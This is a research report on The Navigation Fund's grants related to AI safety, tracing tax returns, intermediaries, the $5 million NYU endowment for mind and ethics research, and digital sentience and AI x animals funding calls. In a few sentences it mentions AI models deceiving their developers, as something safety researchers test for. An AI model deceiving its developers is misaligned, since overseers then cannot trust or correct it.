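# AI safety grants of The Navigation Fund: recipients, amounts and dates

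## What is The Navigation Fund, and where are its grants recorded?

The Navigation Fund is a grantmaking charity in Berkeley, California. Its money comes from Jed McCaleb, who made a fortune in cryptocurrency and co-founded the organization that maintains the Stellar network. When the fund opened to the public in November 2023, it named five causes, including "Safe AI". AI safety is work to prevent serious harm from advanced AI, whether through technical research, training researchers or policy. Although the fund files public tax returns, it is harder than one might expect to establish which AI safety groups it paid and how much, largely because of the route its money takes.

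### Who finances and runs the fund

The fund's registered name is Navigation Charitable Fund, formerly Further Future Foundation, and its number with the US tax authority is 92-1117448. *The Navigation Fund*, an extract of the charity's filings by the data service Cause IQ, dates its formation to 2022. The former name is useful for searching older records because the fund received its one very large gift under it. In 2023 the Silicon Valley Community Foundation granted Further Future Foundation $1.309 billion for "sciences", according to Kindora's profile of the giver, *About Silicon Valley Community Foundation*. Cause IQ lists the same sum as the fund's entire contribution income for that year.

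McCaleb's name does not appear in either account of the transfer, probably because the community foundation sponsors donor-advised funds, as Impala's *Silicon Valley Community Foundation* notes. In a donor-advised fund, a donor gives money to the sponsoring charity and later recommends where it should go, so the sponsor is recorded as the giver. The link to McCaleb comes from other sources. EA Forum's *The Navigation Fund* names him as the funder, and Silicon UK's *Nonprofit Plans To Lease 24,000 Nvidia H100 GPUs For AI* names him as the founder.

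McCaleb does not sit on the fund's board, judging by the 2024 return. Grantable's extract of the return, *Navigation Charitable Fund*, lists Seemay Chou as chair, with Jeff Gramm and Jen Pahlka as members and Randall O'Reilly as a member until July 2024. David Coman-Hidy is president and Andrea Gunn executive vice president. Chou and McCaleb also co-founded the Astera Institute, a separate nonprofit, where McCaleb leads work on neuroscience and artificial general intelligence and Chou is president of the foundation side, according to Astera Institute's *Leadership*. Both signed the Giving Pledge, a public promise by very rich people to donate most of what they own, and their letter commits them to giving away the vast majority of their wealth while alive (Chou and McCaleb, 2025, *Seemay Chou and Jed McCaleb*). The same page reports a $1 billion push through Astera, separate from the fund's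 money and apparently not for safety, to build AI systems modeled on how the human brain learns.

The fund also owns Voltage Park, a cloud computing company with about $500 million of Nvidia chips that it leases to AI developers. Silicon UK describes the company as a wholly owned subsidiary, with any profit going to the fund. Renting out computing power is not a grant.

The fund's total assets fell slightly, from $1.308 billion at the end of 2023 to $1.289 billion a year later, according to Grantable. In 2024 it spent $39.3 million and earned $19.0 million on its investments. At launch it aimed to give $20 million a year across all causes, though one hiring notice attached that figure to AI safety alone. Actual grants rose from about $4.1 million in 2023 to $35.1 million in 2024. By February 2026 the fund's home page, *Advancing bold solutions to the world's most urgent problems*, put annual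 giving at over $60 million, far more than the tax returns show for 2023 or 2024. That figure may include money from outside donors, since the same page advertises regranting and pooled funds for them.

### A changing list of causes

At launch, the fund's website listed Safe AI, farm animal welfare, criminal justice reform, open science and climate change. The wording on AI was the most tentative of the five. The fund said it would "explore opportunities" in Safe AI, while it wrote "We support" for farm animals and "We invest" for climate. It was also recruiting program officers for Safe AI, climate, criminal justice and open science.

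The 2024 return lists program officers for criminal justice, farm animal welfare and open science, but none for AI. This is only weak evidence that the fund had no AI program officer, because a Form 990 (the yearly public return of a US charity) names officers and the better-paid employees, not the whole staff. The list also has no climate officer, although Grantable's *Climate Change Grants*, which tracks the program from April 2026, names Liam St Louis in that role.

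By the middle of 2025, at least one published list of the fund's causes no longer included Safe AI. ResearchConnect's *The Navigation Fund*, a notice for a funding call that closed on July 15, 2025, lists the causes as open science, farm animal welfare, criminal justice, digital sentience and climate change. Digital sentience is the possibility that AI systems are conscious or can suffer. The fund's program covered research and policy work on that question, which is separate from AI safety's concern with harm caused by AI systems. The call offered up to $500,000 for uses of AI in open science, which is also not AI safety but could easily be miscounted as such in a quick search.

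ResearchConnect is a third party, so its list gives only a rough date for the change. The fund's own home page is firmer evidence for the later period. In November 2025 it listed open science, farm animals, criminal justice and climate, with no AI cause. In February 2026 it listed only farm animals, criminal justice and climate. Longview Philanthropy's *Career Transition Fellowships on Digital Sentience* notes that the fund transferred its digital sentience work to the Astera Institute, and Grantable's *Open Science Grants* reports that the open science program has concluded and that the work will continue at Astera. Neither notice mentions Safe AI. Its removal can only be dated to between November 2023 and the summer of 2025, assuming ResearchConnect copied the list correctly.

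In May 2026, the fund's grants page listed the same three causes plus nuclear safety, which the fund supports through a partnership with Longview Philanthropy, an adviser to large donors. Granted AI's *Navigation Fund*, a listing for grant seekers, preserves the page's text. Granted AI put that text under the heading "AI Safety and Governance" and told readers that the sponsor pays for technical safety research. The fund's own text supports neither the heading nor the claim, so the listing is not evidence that the fund had an AI safety program in 2026.

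A funder can make grants in areas its home page doesn't list. It might make a one-off grant outside its named programs, or keep paying installments on an old commitment after closing a program. The list of causes shows where to expect grants, but finding the actual grants requires checking the records.

### Three kinds of record

The fund publishes a list of its grants on navigation.org, which this report calls the grants database. In principle this is the best source for finding out who ultimately received the money, because the fund can name the final recipient even where a payment passed through another charity. Publication is voluntary, however. The fund decides which grants to include and how to label them, and it can remove entries when a program closes or moves elsewhere, so a missing entry is only weak evidence that a grant never existed.

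The Form 990 is a useful source because it is compulsory. Which version a charity files depends on its legal status, and secondary sources disagree about the fund's. The EA Forum page calls it a private foundation, while Holdings' *Navigation Charitable Fund* classes it as a public charity, tax-exempt since March 2023. The second must be right, since Cause IQ lists an ordinary Form 990 for 2023 and private foundations file the 990-PF instead. Charities filing the ordinary form list grants to organizations on an attachment, Schedule I. Its printed heading, which can be seen in Skoll Fund's *Schedule I (Form 990)*, limits it to recipients in the United States, so a grant to a research group in London would not appear there. Small grants may also be missing, because charities need to list only organizations that received more than $5,000.

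Tax returns are also slow to appear. The tax authority received the fund's 2023 return on November 15, 2024, and Cause IQ posted the figures in March 2025, more than two years after any grant made in January 2023. At the same pace, grants from 2025 would not appear there until early 2027.

Announcements by recipients fill some of these gaps. In an example from outside AI, the Open Science Hardware Foundation announced in September 2025 a $50,000 grant from the fund for a consultative event (*Navigation Fund Grant for Open Science Hardware Foundation*, 2025). This made the details public well before a tax return could. But recipients don't have to announce their grants. Many organizations only list their donors, without amounts, and those that received nothing have no reason to mention it.

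Two records of the same grant can differ and both be correct. Suppose the fund agrees in November 2024 to give an organization $900,000 over three years and sends the first $300,000 in January 2025. The grants database might show $900,000 in 2024, while the organization might announce $900,000 in 2025 or report $300,000 as its income for that year. The fund's tax return would show $900,000 in 2024 if the fund records grants when it promises them, or $300,000 in each of three later years if it records them when it pays. A reader could mistake these entries for two or three separate grants. It is safer to treat entries with the same recipient and purpose as one grant unless there is evidence otherwise, and to record the award and payment dates separately.

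### What the 2023 and 2024 returns show

The largest gap in the returns comes from intermediaries, charities that receive a grant and pass the money on. *Navigation Charitable Fund*, a profile by the data service Impala, lists grants of $17.1 million to Vanguard Charitable, $16.6 million to Humane America Animal Foundation and $5 million to New York University. The profile's text dates these grants to 2024, which cannot be right, because they total $38.7 million and the fund gave only $35.1 million that year.

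Impala's totals are consistent with 2023 and 2024 combined. Cause IQ shows two grants in the 2023 return: $1.75 million to Vanguard Charitable and $2.375 million to Food System Innovations. Grantable shows nine grants in 2024, the largest of them $15.38 million. Adding that to Vanguard's 2023 grant gives Impala's $17.1 million. Humane America's total also fits, but only if Humane America and Food System Innovations are one organization under two names, and it received about $14.2 million in 2024 on top of the $2.375 million.

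| Recipient | 2023 | 2024 | Both years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vanguard Charitable | $1.75m | $15.38m | $17.1m |
| Humane America / Food System Innovations | $2.375m | about $14.2m | $16.6m |
| New York University | none | $5m | $5m |
| Six smaller recipients | none | about $0.5m | about $0.5m |
| All grants | $4.125m | $35.1m | $39.2m |

About 87% of the money in Impala's three lines went to the first two recipients, as did 86% of everything the fund granted over the two years. They received all of the fund's grant money in 2023 and 84% of it in 2024.

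The fund's 2023 return strongly suggests that it paid two organizations, which passed the money on to 36 nonprofits. The return's description of the year's work, as Cause IQ reproduces it, lists support for 17 farm animal nonprofits with $2 million, five climate nonprofits with $375,000, and 14 criminal justice nonprofits with $1.6 million. But the list of grants names only Food System Innovations and Vanguard. Food System Innovations received $2.375 million, exactly the total for animals and climate, and Vanguard's $1.75 million is labeled "Criminal Justice Reform". The fund had three employees that year and may simply have wanted someone else to handle the paperwork.

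For 2024 the inference is a little weaker, especially for Food System Innovations. Vanguard Charitable sponsors donor-advised funds, so its whole business is passing money on. Its own return lists the organizations it paid, but the list pools all its donors' accounts and does not show which account a payment came from. Food System Innovations is not a sponsor of that kind, and may have kept some of the $14.2 million for its own work. So the 86% is best read as the share of The Navigation Fund's money whose final recipient its return does not identify.

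The returns still limit how much the fund could have given to AI safety. In 2023 the three program totals account for $3.975 million of $4.125 million, leaving about $150,000, subject to rounding, for anything else. In 2024 the six direct grants outside the top three were small. Grantable lists four of them: $300,000 to VSV Leadership for "prototype development", $70,000 to Fideus Labs for open science, $51,000 to a consultancy for "movement support" and $47,000 to a public relations firm for a digital sentience project. The other two were at most $70,000 each, because that was the median of all nine grants. Grants abroad cannot have been large either, because the fund's total expenses exceeded its listed grants by about $4.2 million, and more than $1.3 million of that went to pay six senior staff.

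No American AI safety organization can have received more than $70,000 directly from the fund in 2024, unless VSV Leadership's prototype or the university's grant (its stated purpose is only "new program area") was related to AI safety. Any larger AI safety grant to an American group that year would otherwise have had to go through Vanguard Charitable or Humane America. Its final recipient could be identified from the grants database or recipients' own accounts of their funding.

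## Which AI safety organizations are on record as grantees?

There is no confirmed grant from the fund to any AI safety organization, whether for technical research, researcher training or policy. The fund may still have made some, because several records that could show a grant have not been checked. It did set out to hire someone to work on such grants.

### The $20 million plan

In November 2023, Vincent Weisser posted *The Navigation Fund launched + is hiring a program officer* on the EA Forum, a site for discussing the most effective ways of doing good. Weisser (2023) wrote in the headline that the fund wanted someone to lead the distribution of "$20M annually for AI safety", working remotely for at least $200,000 a year. Below the headline, he copied text from the fund's website that listed a program officer for Safe AI among six open roles but gave no budget for any of them.

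An earlier version of the EA Forum's topic page on the fund used the same figure differently. It gave $20 million a year as the amount the fund aimed to distribute across "a number of cause areas". An editor later removed the figure. The page's only references are Weisser's post and a Forbes profile of McCaleb, so its $20 million may be Weisser's figure, interpreted differently. The fund's job notice might settle the question, but neither forum page reproduces it. The AI job was apparently part of a wider hiring round, since paigem (2023) shared the fund's openings in open science and climate in *Open positions* on November 3.

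The $20 million seems more likely to be a total for all causes. The website's wording on Safe AI is tentative, which would be odd for a program with a $20 million annual budget. That budget also doesn't fit the fund's later spending, since it would have been 57% of all the fund's grants in 2024.

The fund probably had no AI safety program officer for most of 2024. On Form 990, a charity must list its five best-paid employees who earn more than $100,000, not counting officers and certain senior managers. Grantable's extract of the 2024 return includes only four people who could be in that group: three program officers for other causes, who earned $157,545 to $171,116, and the director of grants and operations. A fifth employee earning over $100,000 would also have been listed, and someone on Weisser's starting salary would have passed that amount in six months. Anyone who took the AI job before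 July 2024 and stayed should therefore be on the list. This could be wrong if the fund hired a contractor or if Grantable cut the list short (it has exactly ten names, including board members). One reader of Weisser's post noticed that the job listings seemed to be gone, but the fund could have removed them either because it had hired someone or because its plans had changed.

### How much the missing evidence could hide

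The tax returns indicate that The Navigation Fund gave little, if anything, directly to American AI safety organizations. None of the seven 2024 grants with a known recipient is labeled AI safety, and the label on New York University's $5 million grant is too vague to count it. The other two 2024 grants totaled at most $76,500, since the smallest grant that year was $6,500, according to Grantable.

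Much more could have gone through intermediaries, which received about $29.6 million in 2024. A recipient's own list of funders might still credit the fund. FAR.AI, a nonprofit that does technical research on AI safety, named its principal supporters in *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026), and the fund is not among them. The five are:

- Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy
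- Schmidt Sciences
- the Survival and Flourishing Fund
- the Center for Security and Emerging Technology
- the AI Safety Fund, which the Frontier Model Forum supports

The announcement covers commitments made in 2025. If these five donors supplied nearly all of the $30 million, they averaged about $6 million each, and the announcement might not have mentioned a donor of a few hundred thousand dollars. The omission makes a very large grant to FAR.AI in 2025 unlikely, but it isn't evidence about earlier years or other organizations.

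A 2026 digest of AI safety funders also leaves the fund out. This is better evidence against a large program, because the digest includes a funder that gave only about $3 million in 2025. By its estimates, a fund giving $20 million that year would have ranked fifth. But the digest is a rough summary open to corrections, and it could easily miss a few small grants. It could also miss money given through a partner. There is no sign that the fund supported AI safety this way, but it does support nuclear safety through Longview Philanthropy, and similar grants for AI safety might appear under Longview's name.

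The fund's low profile among people looking for AI safety money is even weaker evidence. Commenters on Weisser's post were surprised that so few people discussed the fund as a source of funding. But it makes grants by invitation only, according to Impala, so it has little need to advertise.

None of this covers the fund's grants database or the funder pages of the main AI safety groups:

- **Technical research:** METR, Apollo Research, Redwood Research and Timaeus
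- **Training:** MATS and Apart Research, which help people start out in AI safety research
- **Policy:** GovAI, which studies how governments and companies should manage AI
- **Research and advocacy:** the Center for AI Safety

Nothing in particular suggests that any of them received money from the fund, but the fund could still appear on any of these pages or in Manifund's *Trace*, a database of AI safety grants collected from public sources.

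### Grants wrongly credited to the fund

Granted AI's directory entry for the fund's "AI Safety and Governance" program doesn't identify any grants, and it is easy to mistake for a current funding opportunity. It lists organizations and researchers working on AI safety and alignment as eligible, with rolling deadlines or periodic funding windows. However, the fund's own text in the entry doesn't mention these applicants, and says the fund avoids open calls because they waste applicants' time. Much of the entry seems to be stock text, and it quotes typical success rates for federal grants, which don't apply to a private fund.

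McCaleb's personal gifts are also likely to be confused with the fund's grants. The Topos Institute, which does mathematical research, lists him as one of six major donors on its *Supporters* page. The page does not mention The Navigation Fund or give an amount or date for his gift, so the gift may be older than the fund. It lists the Survival and Flourishing Fund separately, among the bodies whose grants paid for the institute's programs, which suggests that McCaleb's gift did not come through that fund either. Any money McCaleb has given to AI safety through the Survival and Flourishing Fund would not be a grant of The Navigation Fund, and neither would a grant from the Astera Institute.

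## What has the fund given for work on AI sentience, and on AI and animals?

The fund's largest known AI-related grant is $5 million to New York University for a center that studies the minds of animals and AI systems. It also backed a 2025 funding call on digital sentience and a smaller 2026 call on AI and animal advocacy, but the organizers did not announce how much it contributed. This work is not AI safety in the usual sense, although funders and directories often group them together.

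### How digital sentience differs from AI safety

AI safety is about harm done by AI systems. Researchers who work on digital sentience study whether people could harm the systems, and what people would owe them if so. For example, they might look for signs that a model has good or bad experiences, while a safety researcher might test whether it deceives its developers.

One reason to count work on AI sentience with AI safety is that the same people often do both. Longview Philanthropy, which ran the 2025 call, wanted applicants who understood how digital sentience interacts with existential risk from AI, according to its *Request for Proposals*. Some research could also serve both purposes. For example, a reliable way to check what a model reports about its internal states might reveal deception as well as suffering. An effective altruism directory filed Longview's call under "AI Safety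 & Policy", in an entry titled *Request for Proposals, Applied Work on Potential Digital Sentience and Society*.

The main reason to keep them apart is that their aims can conflict. Safety researchers want developers to be able to monitor, retrain and shut down AI systems, and some of this might wrong a system that has interests of its own. According to The Digital Minds Newsletter, Aksel Sterri and Peder Skjelbred present a dilemma in which developers of human-level AI either leave it unaligned and risk catastrophe, or align it and commit a serious moral wrong. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) sets out ten challenges in this area. Longview sees a danger in the other direction too, and warned in its 2026 request for proposals that "overzealous sympathy for AI models" could block steps to reduce risks.

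Donors can also want to fund work on AI safety but not on AI sentience. Longview Philanthropy offers large donors a Frontier AI Fund and a separate Digital Sentience Fund. One commenter on its fundraising post endorsed the first but not the second, which they expected to pay for research and recruitment with little bearing on an AI takeover. The manager of the Digital Sentience Fund replied that its main goal was to make the long-term future go well if no takeover happens, though preventing a takeover was also a consideration.

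It makes more sense to list grants for work on AI sentience, and on AI and animals, separately from AI safety grants. This record has no confirmed AI safety grants, and counting the two groups together would bring its total to over $5 million, nearly all of it for a center with a different purpose.

### The New York University endowment

NYU's Center for Mind, Ethics, and Policy grew out of the Mind, Ethics, and Policy Program, which started in fall 2022. In its announcement, the program dated the new endowment to May 2024 and named two founding donors: The Navigation Fund ($5 million) and Polaris Ventures ($1 million). Daily Nous' *NYU Receives $6 Million for Mind, Ethics, & Policy Center* (2024) reported the same amounts that July. The center then opened at the start of the fall semester, according to the student newspaper Washington Square News (2024). Its founder and director is Jeff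 Sebo, a philosopher in the university's environmental studies department.

The endowment is almost certainly the $5 million grant to the university listed in the fund's tax returns, so the two should count as one grant. The recipient and amount match, and so does the year, because the 2023 return names only two other recipients. The purpose listed in the returns, "new program area", also fits, since digital sentience was one of the fund's listed causes by mid-2025. The match also removes most of the doubt about whether the university's grant was for AI safety.

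The $5 million supports the center's work on the consciousness and the moral, legal and political status of both animals and AI systems, and the announcement does not divide the money between the two. The gift is an endowment, which a university normally invests, spending a few percent of it each year. At 4%, it would provide $200,000 a year, enough for a few staff, and would continue to do so after the fund had stopped making grants in this field.

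The only other 2024 grant known to be for digital sentience was $47,000 to a public relations firm. Together, the two grants make up about 14% of the $35.1 million that Grantable reports for the year.

### The Digital Sentience Consortium

On May 28, 2025, Longview announced a Digital Sentience Consortium "in collaboration with" The Navigation Fund and another funder, Macroscopic Ventures. Zach Freitas-Groff, a Longview grantmaker, wrote the announcement, *Digital sentience funding opportunities* (zdgroff, 2025). He argued that only a few dozen people worked full-time on digital sentience, while society might soon make decisions about AI systems that would be hard to reverse. The Digital Minds Newsletter later described the announcement as the first large-scale funding call specifically for this field.

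The consortium offered three kinds of funding, all with a deadline of July 9, 2025:

| Track | Who could apply | What it offered |
|---|---|---|
| Research fellowships | People with a doctorate or similar experience in a technical field, plus some legal scholars and social scientists | One to two years at $55,000 to $100,000 through a university, or $80,000 to $125,000 paid directly |
| Career transition fellowships | Students, AI researchers, civil servants, communications staff and others moving into the field | A living stipend based on length, location and experience |
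| Applied projects | New or existing organizations, academics and other project leaders | No fixed amount |

According to Longview Philanthropy's *Research Fellowships on Digital Sentience*, fellows hosted by a university would also get a research budget worth 10% of their salary. Longview was choosing people rather than projects, so it asked for possible research directions mainly to judge an applicant's promise and interest in the subject. Funding after the first year depended on the fellow still meeting the program's requirements. Fellows in both programs would be invited to an annual summit at the New York University center, so the fund was supporting both the host and some of the likely attendees.

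In the broader applied track, Longview wanted to fund conferences, mentoring, new organizations, and research on how political systems might respond to AI systems with their own preferences. It also invited work on helping AI companies build models that consider the interests of all sentient beings. That last topic is the closest to AI safety because it concerns how developers shape a model's values.

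#### Who received the money

There appears to be no public list of awards. One recipient, Austin Meek, a doctoral student at the University of Delaware, credits both the consortium and the UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project on his website. He works on monitoring and controlling AI systems and on tests for digital minds. He doesn't mention the amount, the track, or which of the consortium's three funders paid, so his award can't count as an AI safety grant from The Navigation Fund, even though some of his research is clearly AI safety.

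A fuller list of the consortium's awards may never appear. Longview reports on its private funds, including the Digital Sentience Fund, only to donors, partly so that it can support confidential projects. The consortium was a separate effort, but Longview may well treat its awards the same way.

The only dollar figure in circulation comes from Longview's appeal for the Digital Sentience Fund, as reproduced by Granted AI. Longview mentions about $2.5 million in vetted projects from the recently closed consortium, but those projects still needed money. Longview also names the training program MATS as an example of a strong opportunity, which is not evidence that MATS received anything from the consortium or from The Navigation Fund.

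#### What the fund paid

Freitas-Groff's announcement gives neither the consortium's total budget nor each partner's contribution. Assuming an equal split would be guesswork, since one partner might have supplied most of the money and another mainly advice.

The fund's 2025 tax return might help if it shows a payment to Longview. But the fund could instead have paid grantees directly or through an intermediary. It might have paid nothing for some of the awards if Astera took over the work before those awards were due.

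### The transfer to the Astera Institute

The transfer probably took place between July and November 2025. Longview's note about it, on the pages for both fellowship programs, is undated. But ResearchConnect still listed digital sentience among the fund's causes for a call that closed on July 15, and the fund's home page no longer listed it by November. Both dates are approximate because either list may have been out of date.

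The note on Longview Philanthropy's career fellowships page fits this timing. That page describes applications as closed, which they were after July 9. The applied projects page has no such note and is still worded as though applications were open.

It is less clear what Astera did with the program. In *Sharpening Astera's focus*, McCaleb and Chou (2026) announced in February that the institute would concentrate on intelligence, both biological and artificial, and on the use of AI in the life sciences, but did not mention digital sentience. According to The Digital Minds Newsletter, Astera plans to spend more than $600 million over a decade on neuroscience led by Doris Tsao, including research on how the brain produces conscious experience. That research could help people judge whether an AI system is conscious, but it is very different from the consortium's work on law, policy and public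 debate, and nothing indicates that it replaced the fund's program.

Even if Astera continued the program, it might have made few grants. McCaleb and Chou wrote that the institute also uses hiring, contracts, competitions and for-profit investments. Any grants it made would count as Astera's rather than The Navigation Fund's, even though the two organizations share leadership.

Longview ran a similar call in 2026, now using the term "digital minds", and closed it on July 24. It offered larger sums, with typical grants for applied work expected to start between $50,000 and $2 million and research fellowships paying up to $150,000 a year. Longview said in its announcement that much of what it wanted was unchanged from the year before, but it named neither The Navigation Fund nor Astera as a partner. The 2025 partnership therefore doesn't show that the fund paid for any of the 2026 awards.

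### AI and animal advocacy

The fund's most recent known support for work involving AI is for animals. In January 2026, *Request for Proposals for AI x Animals* (Xia and Taylor, 2026) invited proposals for a pooled fund supported by The Navigation Fund, Coefficient Giving and the Stray Dog Institute. Kevin Xia and Max Taylor organized the call in a personal capacity, not as part of their jobs at the animal advocacy groups Hive and Animal Charity Evaluators.

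The pool held over $300,000 at launch, and the organizers hoped to raise up to $200,000 more. They expected to support 5 to 20 projects, typically with $10,000 to $50,000 each. Applications closed on April 30, and the organizers planned to make final recommendations by late July. They thanked the three supporters but didn't say how much each gave. The Navigation Fund's share must have been less than the whole pool, so it was small compared with the university endowment.

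The money was for helping animal advocates use AI and prepare for its effects on farming. Xia and Taylor suggested training charity staff, building tools to analyze legislation, and studying whether AI might make it practical to farm new species on a large scale. They were particularly worried about automated livestock farming, which could change the daily lives of billions of animals. A very broad definition of AI safety might include some of this work, since it concerns harm that AI could help cause. But the call was mainly about strengthening the animal movement, and it fits better with the fund's long-standing program on farm animals.

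### An unconfirmed book grant

The fund may also have supported Jonathan Birch's *The Edge of Sentience* (2024), a book about how to treat beings that might be able to suffer, including animals and AI systems. The amount and date of any such grant are unconfirmed, though the book's acknowledgments might mention one. The grant would belong with the fund's work on sentience rather than AI safety.
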